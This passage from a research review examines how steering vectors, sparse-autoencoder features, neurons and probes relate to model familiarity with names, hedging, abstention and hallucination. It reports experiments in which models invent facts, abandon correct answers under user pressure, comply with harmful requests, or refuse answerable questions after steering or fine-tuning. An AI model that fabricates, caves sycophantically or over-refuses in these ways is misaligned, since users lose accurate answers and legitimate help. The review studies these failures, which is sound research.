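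Ji and colleagues describe the results with predicted scores as somewhat worse but comparable, which is fair for NQ-Open. But using predicted rather than measured scores reduced the improvement from 4.3 points to 1.0 on TriviaQA and from 12.1 to 4.0 on PopQA. On both sets, random vectors with measured scores did better than the real direction with predicted ones, so choosing which replies to alter mattered at least as much as choosing the vector.

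A useful control, missing here, would be to keep the real direction but shuffle the steering strengths among the flagged questions. The total strength would stay the same, so any loss of selectivity would show how much selectivity depends on matching strength to entropy.

### Hedging and knowing as separate signals

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied confidence stated as a number from 0 to 100 in versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, they trained one probe to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it would state. Both probes worked reasonably well, but their directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04.

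Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so this result shows only that the probes are no more similar than unrelated vectors. The result also depends on the method and the prompt. Miao and Ungar also computed directions by subtracting averages, as Ji and colleagues did. With that method, the similarity reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and fell as low as −0.63 when it also solved the problem in the same reply.

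They derived their steering direction with fewer confounds than Ji and colleagues did. They put each question to the model under 11 prompts that encouraged different levels of confidence, then compared high-confidence and low-confidence runs of the same question, so differences in difficulty or familiarity between questions cancel out. Steering one way along this direction raised Mistral's average stated confidence on competition maths problems from 65% to 99%, and steering the other way lowered it to 23%. The model only rated its confidence in these runs and did not solve the problems, so its stated confidence changed without any change in its ability.

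Like Ji and colleagues, they then use a separate estimate to set the steering strength. The accuracy probe predicts how likely the model is to be right, and the steering moves the stated confidence to that level. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 35 points to 3 in Mistral, from 15 to 4 in Llama and from 36 to 11 in Qwen. The information about accuracy again comes from outside the steered direction, so a developer who has the probe could print its prediction and skip the steering.

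*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) controls for correctness differently. It builds its high- and low-confidence vectors only from questions the model got right, so the vectors can't be capturing a difference between right and wrong answers.

A model can also hedge when a task doesn't involve recalling facts. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short logic stories. In one, a pencil is in a red, a white or a blue box, and it isn't in the white one. The model should say that the pencil "might" be in the blue box. If the story also rules out the red box, the model should say "is". The researchers found 20 transcoder features that were more active in the uncertain stories and that pushed the model towards words like "might".

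On stories where the model had hedged correctly, switching off these 20 features made it stop hedging in every case. Switching off the top 20 certainty features or random features had no effect. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that the model asserts by default and hedges only when a small group of features overrides that default. Haiku's circuit for unfamiliar names has the opposite default, but the two findings don't conflict because that circuit controls refusals about people.

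The features could also correct errors. Multiplying the features' activations by 2.5 led to a suitably hedged reply on 32 of 34 stories where the model had wrongly said "is". The researchers boosted the features only on stories the model had got wrong, so these figures don't show how many needless hedges the boost would cause elsewhere. Multiplying may be safer than adding a fixed vector, because it leaves inactive features at zero.

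The effect carried over only partly to other ways of expressing doubt. Tripling the same features corrected 30 of 82 overconfident answers when the instructions offered "I don't know" as a reply. When the model had to rate its certainty from 1 to 5, tripling them corrected only 1 of 241, because the model was already giving nearly all its probability to 5. An intervention that makes a model sound less sure may not change its ratings, and its effect on hedging poorly predicts its effect on abstention. Steering can also change abstention directly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), adding a vector for confidence to Gemma 3 27B's activations made the model abstain less on multiple-choice questions, and subtracting the vector made it abstain more.

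## Are the effects specific to these features?

If the known-entity and unknown-entity features affect refusals because they track recognition, directions unrelated to recognition should not have the same effect. An easy test of this uses random features in Gemma 2 and random vectors in the hedging experiments. A harder test uses directions that researchers found for other reasons, such as features that carry facts about one person, or a vector derived by telling a model to make things up.

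### Giving Batkin the features for Jordan

An independent researcher repeated Anthropic's comparison of Michael Jordan with the invented Michael Batkin in the base version of Gemma 2 2B, using transcoders. Without steering, the model gave "basketball" a probability of 72.8% after "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". For Batkin, the most likely next word was "golf", and "basketball" had a probability of 3.4%. The researcher then took the 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin and boosted them in the Batkin prompt.

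| Strength of the boost | Probability of "basketball" for Batkin | Likeliest next word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.4% | golf (12.1%) |
| 1× | 8.7% | golf (14.4%) |
| 2× | 12.5% | basketball |
| 5× | 1.6% | course (28.3%) |
| 10× | 0.6% | course (23.3%) |

The researcher concluded that entity-recognition features are enough to cause a hallucination, but the boosted set contained about four-fifths of the 5,804 transcoder features active on the Jordan prompt, almost certainly including features for basketball itself. A familiarity signal alone should make the model more likely to name some sport for Batkin, without favouring basketball. That is roughly what happened in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where raising the "known answer" features produced "Chess". The rise of "basketball" in Gemma looks more like a transfer of facts about Jordan.

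The base model also did not refuse before the boost. It guessed golf then and basketball afterward, and both answers are made up.

In one of the two controls that failed, removing all 4,697 Jordan-only features from the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" by 30.5 points, from 72.8% to 42.3%, but removing random sets of the same size lowered it by about 29 points on average. This control is hard to interpret, though. Removing an inactive feature has no effect, so the random sets must have contained many active ones. If the researcher drew them from the 5,804 features active on the prompt, about 81% of each random set would also have been Jordan-only features, and the two removals would do similar damage whatever the features represent.

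The other control removed 106 features that were active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but for none of the invented names. These are the experiment's best candidates for general recognition features. Removing them lowered the model's prediction by 1.8%, compared with 7.0% for random sets of 535 features. Scaled down to 106 features, the random effect would be about 1.4%, so the shared features may have mattered slightly more per feature than random ones. But the effect may not scale with the number of features removed, so a fair comparison would need random sets of 106. A recognition signal might also have little effect in a base model when the task is to name a sport, not to decide whether to answer.

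In Arabic, boosting worked over a narrower range of strengths for some names. The researcher tracked the probability of the Arabic word for "ball", which begins the names of both basketball and football. Boosting Jordan's Arabic features at normal strength raised this probability from 18.7% to 28.0% for Batkin, but doubling the strength lowered it to 5.2%. At three times normal strength, the most likely next word was the German "gegen" ("against").

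The Eiffel Tower's Arabic features still worked at double strength. When prompted in Arabic, the model wrongly placed the tower in Dubai, and boosting those features for an invented tower raised "Dubai" from 2.8% to 7.5%. We would expect the mistake to transfer like this if the features carry associations with a name as well as recognition of it.

### Features that respond to a text and features that change it

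The Jordan features, like Ferrando and colleagues' entity features, came from a search for features that are active on some names and not on others. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that the inputs a feature is active on are a poor guide to the effect of steering it.

They first listed the 20 word pieces that each feature's direction most strongly promotes when multiplied by the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. They then gave the feature two scores:

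- The *input score* is the share of the word pieces that activate the feature most strongly that are also on its list.
- The *output score* measures how much boosting the feature promotes the words on its list after a neutral opening, "In my experience,".

For the output score, they take the highest-ranked word piece on the list and calculate

P = p × (1 − r/V)

where p is its probability, r is its rank among all possible next word pieces and V is the size of the vocabulary. The score is P with the boost minus P without it.

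Arad and colleagues scored 100 features in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores but output scores near zero. Features in the last third tended to show the reverse, and those in between tended to score low on both. Very few features scored high on both.

One feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no relevant effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81 for words about hair. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

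Discarding features with low output scores improved steering on AxBench, a benchmark that rates whether a steered reply contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows instructions. In the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the average score rose from 0.29 without filtering to 0.55 with it at layer 20 (a factor of 1.9), and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31 (a factor of 1.2). The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe is relative to the lower scores AxBench's creators had reported.

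The entity features in Gemma 2 2B are at layers 13 and 15 of 26, in or near the range where both scores tend to be low. A low output score there wouldn't show that a feature has no influence on refusals, because the score is based on particular words. A recognition feature would act through later layers, and a refusal can begin in many ways.

The finding matters more for how researchers choose features. In a search like Ferrando and colleagues', a feature that influences refusals more but separates known from unknown names less cleanly could easily rank too low to be tested. Of their two features, the one that separates names better has the weaker effect on refusals. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports, for several steering methods and tasks, that choosing features only by how their activations correlate with a behaviour is suboptimal.

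A small hackathon project on medical questions ran into the same problem. The team trained classifiers to predict hallucinations from the features of an SAE for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with around 60% accuracy. Steering with one feature that the classifiers relied on, labelled "The model should not recommend technological or medical interventions", only seemed to increase hallucinations. Steering with another, labelled as medical imaging techniques, reduced the hallucination rate by almost 6% at one strength, against a baseline of 26%, but raised it to as much as 75% at others. Such a small reduction, at the best of several strengths, is weak evidence that the feature is related to what the model knows.

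### A persona vector for making things up

In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic, introduced *persona vectors*, which are directions for character traits such as a tendency to hallucinate. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. It uses five pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other discourages it. The model answers 20 questions under each of the ten prompts, which gives 200 replies. The vector is the difference between the average activations under the two kinds of prompt, much like Ji and colleagues' direction for expressed doubt. But here both sides use the same questions, as in Miao and Ungar's experiment, so the vector mainly reflects the difference between being instructed to fabricate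 and being instructed not to.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested persona vectors for hallucination and sycophancy on Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The unsteered models scored between 4% and 34% on these traits, and subtracting the matching vector brought every score below 6%. But at full strength, the hallucination vector also reduced the coherence of Llama's replies to 40%, while coherence stayed above 89% in every other case. Llama's low hallucination score may therefore be partly due to replies that no longer made much sense. The trait scores also don't measure how many correct answers a model lost, so they don't establish whether the steering selectively reduced hallucination or suppressed correct answers too.

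In Izawa and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, coherence fell earlier and more steeply when they added a persona vector, which steers the model towards a trait, than when they subtracted it. For hallucination, some of that fall comes from how coherence was measured. The judge's definition of coherence includes the absence of hallucinations, so a fluent answer can lose points for being made up.

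They also measured the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. For every trait they tested except hallucination, five of the six, steering changed the score by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths where ordinary replies had become incoherent. So MMLU is a poor test of whether steered text is usable, but the results suggest that the hallucination vector interferes with knowledge more than the others do.

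Izawa and colleagues traced much of the effect to three attention heads in a single layer of each model. The same heads contributed strongly to all six traits, including evil, humour and passion. Steering only these heads changed the traits with less damage to coherence than steering the residual stream. If the hallucination vector works largely through heads that also make replies funny or passionate, it probably acts on the manner of the reply more than on an estimate of what the model has learned. The overlap isn't perfect, since the most effective attention layer in Qwen was 19 for hallucination and 20 for the other traits.

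Developers can also add a persona vector while fine-tuning a model, then remove it afterwards. This method, called *preventative steering*, is meant to reduce how much training shifts the weights toward the trait. Chen and Arditi report in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering* that, on clean training data, it lowered an already low hallucination score to about zero, with a negligible effect on MMLU.

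Tang and colleagues trained on data designed to produce the trait and got a much weaker result. Even at the highest strength, hallucination scores stayed at 70% or more in all three models, and at 95% in Llama. The same steering changed how often the models refused harmful requests by far more than it changed hallucination. MMLU scores alone would have suggested few side effects, because they varied by at most 2.1 points across strengths. These results come from single runs, so small differences between strengths mean little, but the change in refusals was large in every model.

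### Neurons that are active during wrong answers

SAE features and persona vectors are directions that researchers construct. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, worked instead with the model's own neurons, the individual units inside each MLP. They studied six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, in these steps:

1. Ask each question from TriviaQA ten times, and keep 1,000 that the model always gets right and 1,000 that it always gets wrong without ever declining.
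2. For each word piece, divide the length of the vector that a neuron writes by the length of its layer's whole MLP output. This gives the neuron's share of the output.
3. Average these shares over the words that state the answer, such as a name or a date, and separately over the rest of the reply.
4. Train a classifier to pick out the answer words of wrong replies, with a penalty that sets most neurons' weights to zero.

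The neurons with positive weights, called "H-Neurons", make up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons. On new TriviaQA questions, a classifier using them identified wrong answers with an accuracy of 70% to 84%, compared with 56% to 68% for one using the same number of random neurons. Results were less consistent on questions about invented things. Accuracy was 97% in Llama 3.3 70B but 43% in Llama 3.1 8B, where random neurons reached 51%.

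Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured how often the models accepted a false premise, followed a misleading passage, gave up a correct answer when the user questioned it, or went along with a harmful request. Compliance generally rose with the multiplier on all four tests, though not always steadily. The average slope was about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points per unit, going from 0 to 3 raises compliance by roughly 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones.

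Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply, and that hallucinating is one result of it. On this account, suppressing them reduces false answers by weakening that tendency, without changing the model's estimate of what it knows. When a model gives up a correct answer under mild pressure, lack of knowledge is clearly not the cause. The test with misleading passages is less convincing because it counts following the supplied text as a failure, when a user who supplies a text often wants the model to follow it.

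Gao and colleagues used random neurons as a control only for predicting errors. They report no test in which they scaled random neurons, so some of the rise in compliance could come from disturbing the model, regardless of which neurons are scaled. The four tests also don't measure how suppression changes hallucinations on ordinary factual questions, or how many right answers are lost there.

Side effects are hard to judge for a similar reason. Gao and colleagues chose the number of neurons partly so that the model would still do well on TriviaQA with those neurons suppressed, which means good performance there would partly reflect that choice. They acknowledge that simply turning the neurons up or down isn't enough to reduce hallucinations while keeping a model helpful.

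### Directions for unanswerable questions

A question can be unanswerable even when every name in it is familiar. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) gave Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B a passage and a question, and told them to reply "unanswerable" if the passage did not contain the answer. One of the four datasets uses documents written for the purpose that aren't on the web, so the models couldn't answer from memory.

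They subtracted the average activation on answerable questions from the average on unanswerable ones, at each layer and at several positions just before the reply. They then chose the resulting direction that most increased the probability of the first token of "unanswerable" when added to the model's activations. Arad and colleagues' results support selecting directions this way, by their effect on the output.

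The chosen direction also works as a detector. When Lavi and colleagues sorted questions by its strength, the average F1 score was about 84% in Llama and 82% in Gemma. Steering with it was far less discriminating:

| Steering strength | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Abstention on answerable questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +2 | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| −2 | 19.4% | 2.0% |

A feature can distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions well and still not let us control abstention on them separately, because steering adds the same amount to every question's score. Suppose unanswerable questions score 1, answerable ones score −1, and the model abstains when the score is above 0. Adding 2 moves the scores to 3 and 1, so the model abstains on both. The scores still differ, but the difference no longer affects the decision.

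Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, looked for a direction common to three kinds of unanswerable question: passages without the answer, maths problems with no solution and questions with false premises. They computed one direction for each kind, **d**₁, **d**₂ and **d**₃, scaled them to length 1, and found the unit vector **v** that maximises

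(**v** · **d**₁)² + (**v** · **d**₂)² + (**v** · **d**₃)²

The maximum is 3 if the three directions are identical and 1 if they are at right angles. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, **v** captured between 55% and 67% of the possible total of 3, compared with 33% for directions at right angles. So the three kinds of question have much in common but are not the same.

Adding **v** made the models abstain on 78% to 100% of similar questions that they had previously answered. A random vector of the same length did so on at most 13%, although Lim and colleagues tried only one per model. Adding **v** also made the models abstain on 88% to 93% of TriviaQA questions, which they answer from memory. So a direction derived without sorting names by familiarity can produce as many knowledge refusals as Gemma 2's unknown-entity feature. The added vector was about 65% as long as a typical residual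 stream vector in Llama and Qwen, and only 5% as long in Gemma 3. Ferrando and colleagues used one about twice as long as a typical residual stream vector in Gemma 2 2B.

Some of these abstentions are false statements. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (Cleopatra), the steered Llama replied that there was no record of such a person, and the steered Gemma 3 called it a trick question and said that neither man had children. Neither model had abstained before steering. Qwen both said it could not answer and gave an answer in 60% of its replies to the three original kinds of question, and withheld an answer entirely in only 28%.

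Subtracting **v** had the opposite effect, but here the random direction also had a large effect. On unanswerable questions where the models had always abstained, subtracting **v** lowered abstention to between 7% and 22%, depending on the model, and the random direction lowered it to between 58% and 82%. It seems that many kinds of disturbance can easily stop a model from correctly declining an unanswerable question.

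Adding the direction also made the models hold back on subjective questions and in open-ended conversation, and subtracting it weakened their refusals of harmful requests. Lim and colleagues leave open whether the direction is specific to abstention or reflects a general tendency to withhold.

Steering may do little to reduce made-up answers to factual questions. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) tested steering on structurally unanswerable questions in 16 models. Using the best strength in each case, it reports that the hallucination rate fell by an average of 13 percentage points for maths and 9 for code, but only 0.4 for facts. The factual rate improved in 4 of the 16 models. Choosing the best strength after testing favours steering, which makes the result for facts more discouraging.

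### How steering one feature moves others

Side effects on other behaviours are to be expected when directions overlap. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, gives an approximation for small pushes. If steering adds α**d** and **g** is the direction in which some later feature is most sensitive, with a length equal to that sensitivity, then

change in the later feature ≈ α (**g** · **d**)

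A direction that lies close to many others will therefore move many features at once.

Duan steered with 300 SAE features in each of four models, including Gemma 2 2B. Duan measured whether each feature pushed the model's predictions in the same direction in different texts, and how many later features it disturbed for a given effect on those predictions. Statistics computed before steering, such as how crowded a feature's direction is, partly predicted both measures, but they did so least well in Gemma 2 2B. In that model, the features these statistics rated as cleaner did disturb fewer later features, but their effects were not reliably more consistent across texts.

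The unknown-entity feature's effects on Gemma are not perfectly consistent either. When Che and Li repeated the original steering on 400 questions, 197 replies changed from an answer to an abstention, but 13 changed the other way. They used α = 400, whereas Duan used α = 1. At α = 400, the approximation for small pushes no longer reliably predicts which other features will change.

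## Recognising a name and knowing the answer

A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact that a question asks for. It can also sometimes answer correctly about a name it has never seen. That makes four combinations:

| | The model can answer | The model can't answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar name | In what year was Charles Darwin born? Mistral 7B correctly says 1809. | In what year was A. A. Milne born? Mistral 7B says 1892, ten years too late. |
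| Unfamiliar name | Which country is a little-known person with a typically Polish name from? A model can guess Poland. | In which city was Brenda Johnston born? A model might say Portland. |

The two Mistral replies come from *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025). The Johnston example comes from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which left citizenship questions out of its tests because the name often reveals the answer.

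Models often recognise a name without knowing the fact being asked about, and a refusal based on recognition alone would miss these cases. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that as companies, places and other entities become more prominent, models get much better at naming them but only slightly better at dating them. Models gave a wrong founding year in as many as 37–47% of cases, compared with under 1% for capital cities, because any plausible four-digit number can serve as a guess.

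Newer models have this gap too, though a smaller one. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised 93% of a set of public figures and Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised 99%. For the people they recognised, both models almost always gave the right age but gave the wrong country of residence about one time in eight. Both also made mistakes in recognition. Sonnet treated 5% of made-up names as known and Gemini 20%. When a name closely resembled a famous one, Sonnet mistook it for the famous person's 66% of the time and Gemini 95%.

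However, a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between two scientists, and separately asked them two simpler questions about the facts that decide the choice. In one Claude setting, the model answered both simpler questions correctly for 61% of its wrong choices and failed both for at most 5.5%. "Unknown fact" in the table therefore covers both facts the model never learned and facts it learned but fails to use.

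### Why famous and invented names are a poor test of knowledge

A test that contrasts famous names with invented ones covers only two of the four combinations of name and fact, a familiar name with a known fact and an unfamiliar name with an unknown fact. A signal for familiarity and a signal for knowing the answer would both be high in the first case and low in the second, so they would get the same score on this test.

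Adding some famous people whose facts the model doesn't know helps less than one might expect. Suppose a test has 100 questions about famous people, of which the model gets 80 right, and 100 about invented people, of which it gets none right. Take a signal that is 1 for every famous name and 0 for every invented one. As a predictor of right answers, it ranks all 80 right answers above the 100 wrong ones about invented people and ties with the 20 wrong ones about famous people. Counting ties as half,

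AUROC = (100 + ½ × 20) / 120 ≈ 0.92

Among the famous people alone, the same signal has an AUROC of 0.5, so it separates the 80 from the 20 no better than chance. A high AUROC for predicting correct answers can therefore come entirely from familiarity if the test mixes famous and obscure names.

Ferrando and colleagues sorted names by what Gemma 2 could recall, which is better than sorting them by fame. But they counted a name as known only if the model recalled several facts about it, and most of those names will be familiar ones. To separate recognising a name from knowing the answer, researchers have to compare right and wrong answers among names that are about equally familiar.

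### Familiarity and accuracy in four Polish models

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, made this comparison in Bielik, a family of Polish language models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The study measures activations and does not steer them. It covers athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 real but obscure and 42 invented names of each type. Every prompt is a request to say in one sentence who or what the name refers to.

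Brzezinka's main measures describe how widely activity is spread over the neurons of a layer at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to answer. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, its share of the total is pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σ aⱼ², and one measure of concentration is

IPR = Σ pᵢ²

If four neurons are equally active and the rest are inactive, the IPR is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If only one neuron is active, it is 1. The other measure is the entropy of the shares. Neither measure needs labelled examples, unlike the linear probes Brzezinka also trained.

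The better of the two spread measures separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 for every type of name and every model size. Picking the best layer and measure after the fact inflates such scores, but when Brzezinka shuffled the labels and repeated the whole selection, the scores for athletes rarely exceeded about 0.71. Famous athletes differed as clearly from obscure real ones (0.97 to 1.00), so the odd look of invented names doesn't fully explain the result. Their spelling may have contributed, though, because the models' activity also distinguished obscure athletes from invented ones to some extent (0.70 to 0.82).

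For athletes, Brzezinka also sampled five answers per name and had Claude Opus 4.8 grade the answers about the famous ones. Both the strict and the lenient grading require all five answers to be correct, but the lenient grading allows omissions and answers cut off by the length limit.

| Bielik model | Famous vs invented, spread of activity | Famous vs invented, linear probe | Famous athletes fully correct (of 42), strict | Fully correct, lenient |
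| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5B | 0.98 | 1.00 | 2 | 16 |
| 7B | 0.96 | 0.99 | 10 | 24 |
| 11B | 0.97 | 1.00 | 19 | 33 |

The smallest model separates famous from invented athletes almost perfectly, but under the strict grading it describes none of the famous ones without error. Small models usually identify the person correctly and then add an invented achievement, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. The contrast between famous and invented names is so easy that every model scores near the maximum, so the ability to separate them may still improve with size in ways this test can't detect.

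Separating right from wrong answers about the famous athletes was much harder. A probe on the 11B model gave the best result with a reasonable number of cases, an AUROC of 0.93, but only 9 of the 42 athletes were in the "wrong" group. On the same athletes, the spread of activity scored 0.68, no better than the uncertainty of the first word of the answer (0.70). In the most balanced comparison, 23 wrong against 19 right in the 1.5B model, the probe scored 0.58, lower than a probe trained on shuffled labels. Brzezinka concludes that none of the measures tracks reliability the way it tracks familiarity.

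Semantic entropy predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.78, 0.83 and 0.87 in the three larger models, which Brzezinka counts as a win over the spread of activity. However, this comparison pools all 126 athletes, including the obscure and invented ones. In the 11B model, the answers were fully correct for 19 athletes and not for the other 107, 23 of whom were famous. If no answer about an obscure or invented athlete counted as correct, a signal that only recognised famous names would score (84 + ½ × 23) / 107 ≈ 0.89. The same calculation gives 0.84 for the 4.5B model and 0.86 for the 7B one, so semantic entropy did slightly worse in all three than name recognition alone would have. Its score among the famous athletes alone would be more informative.

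The models barely used the familiarity signal. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented ones, they refused twice (both times the 11B model) and hedged once. The request for a one-sentence answer probably discouraged refusals, but it can't be the whole reason. Given the same prompts, Google's Gemma 4 12B refused all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes and 28 of the obscure ones, compared with 7 of the famous ones. The smaller Gemma 4 E4B didn't refuse all five times for any athlete.

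A model can contain a readable signal without acting on it. Ferrando and colleagues suggested that chat training teaches a model to refuse by connecting refusals to a signal that is already there. In the Bielik family, training seems never to have made this connection.

Gemma 4 12B also shows the limits of refusing based on familiarity. Under the strict grading, its replies were fully correct for only 7 of the 42 famous athletes, and it refused every time for another 7. For the remaining 28, it answered at least once, and at least one reply failed. Many of these athletes are mainly famous in Poland, so Gemma may have recognised some of them only vaguely.

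### False answers that draw on what a model associates with a name

Cheang and colleagues classify false answers by how they arise. If "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together in a model's training data, the model may correctly output that he studied there, but it may also output that he was born there. The researchers call the second answer an *associated hallucination*, because it comes from something the model has learned about Obama. The guess that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland is an *unassociated hallucination*, because the model has learned nothing about Johnston.

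Researchers asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth in 12,293 prompts. To classify each false answer, they blocked attention to the name and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next word changed. They counted the answer as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and otherwise as unassociated. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated false ones and 7,381 unassociated false ones.

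Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that associated errors depend on attention to the name by definition, so they also corrupted the activations at the name and at the last token, layer by layer. Both interventions disturbed associated errors in much the same way as correct answers and had less effect on unassociated errors.

In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) compared real and invented names in Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for a nearly identical one and looking up which words the difference promoted. For the inventor Nikola Tesla, these included "alternating" and "electric". For the made-up inventor Ludvig von Vogelkirche, they were only fragments of his name, though the model readily credited him with the first practical electric motor. The model's uncertainty about its next word, measured as entropy, can be similar for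 real and invented names. It was 2.14 for the height of New Zealand's Mount Cook, which Phi-2 gave correctly, and 2.36 for that of the invented Mount Silverhorn. Tuomi chose these pairs by hand, so they illustrate the contrast but do not measure how general it is.

If familiarity mostly reflects whether such associations are available, it can't warn a model about the Chicago error, where an association is the cause. Cheang and colleagues' detection results fit this. They trained classifiers to separate each kind of false answer from correct ones:

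| AUROC in Llama 3 8B | Associated errors vs correct | Unassociated errors vs correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activations at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the name on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 |

All five methods detect unassociated errors well and associated ones poorly. The last row uses the number of people who read someone's Wikipedia page, which doesn't measure the state of the model but detects unassociated errors almost as well as the activations do. Much of the success in the right-hand column may therefore come from recognising obscure people.

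The two kinds of error don't correspond closely to familiar and unfamiliar names. Among the least popular people, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among the most popular, 52% were correct, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors. Even for well-known people, most false answers didn't depend strongly on the name. Cheang and colleagues don't report classifier results separately by popularity, so their results don't show whether a classifier can detect these errors for well-known people.

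The low scores for associated errors also come partly from the selection rule, which picks false answers that depend on the name at least as much as a typical correct answer does. This removes one difference a classifier could have used. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) separated errors by whether the model had the relevant knowledge, and found that simple classifiers could moderately distinguish the two kinds from each other and from correct answers. A score of 0.69 also indicates moderate separation.

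Training a model to refuse had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 false answers replaced with refusals and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. When the false answers were unassociated errors, the trained model refused 82% of new questions that had produced such errors, 28% of those that had produced associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. So it was no more likely to refuse questions that had led to associated errors than questions it had answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, it still refused only 33% of new questions that had produced them.

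If the first set of rates held across Llama's full set of prompts, the training would cut coverage from 100% to about 39% and raise accuracy among answers from 29% to 51%. Associated errors, which look like knowledge, would make up 43% of the remaining false answers, up from 16%.

### Signals about the question

Other researchers have found signals that seem to depend on the question and not only on the name. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of a question, before the model had written anything, and subtracted the average before wrong answers from the average before right ones. A new question's score is its strength along the resulting direction, **w**. They computed **w** from trivia questions in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested it on other subjects. For comparison, they asked each model to state its confidence and trained classifiers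 that saw only the text of the question. These are the AUROCs for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B:

| Questions | Direction **w** | Question text only | Stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Country of a city | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| School maths problems | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

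The direction predicts success on several kinds of factual question it wasn't computed from, but not on maths word problems. The results for people and cities could still be due to familiarity. In Mistral 7B, the highest-scoring correct answers included the birth years of Darwin and Albert Einstein, and Milne was among the highest-scoring wrong answers.

The medal questions are better evidence. They ask, for example, which country won the men's team gymnastics in 1948, and contain no obscure name that could reveal how hard they are. The 70B model's AUROC of 0.77 suggests that it has some information about whether it can answer a particular question. The evidence is weaker for the five smaller models, which scored between 0.59 and 0.68. Four of them beat the better of the two comparison methods, but by less than 0.08, and Qwen 2.5 7B did worse than the classifier given only the text of the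 question. The scores may also partly reflect familiarity with the sport or the year of the Games.

Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt asked for an answer, and those questions had lower scores than the ones the models got wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as a sign that **w** also captures confidence. They counted these replies as wrong when they computed **w**, which would explain why those questions scored low, but not why they scored lower than the other questions counted as wrong.

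A model can also produce unfamiliar names itself. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag made-up names, dates and citations while a model is writing a long answer. The labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet, which looked up each item on the web. In Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe separated invented items from real ones with an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also makes small changes to the model's weights reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a form of semantic entropy.

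Their probes, trained on one model, worked almost as well on text that another model had written. The probes therefore can't depend entirely on the writing model's estimate of its own knowledge, and may instead respond to whether an item looks familiar or plausible to the model reading it. But the linear probe scored 0.86 on competition maths, where it had to pick out wrong solutions that contain no names, so it probably responds to more than familiar names.

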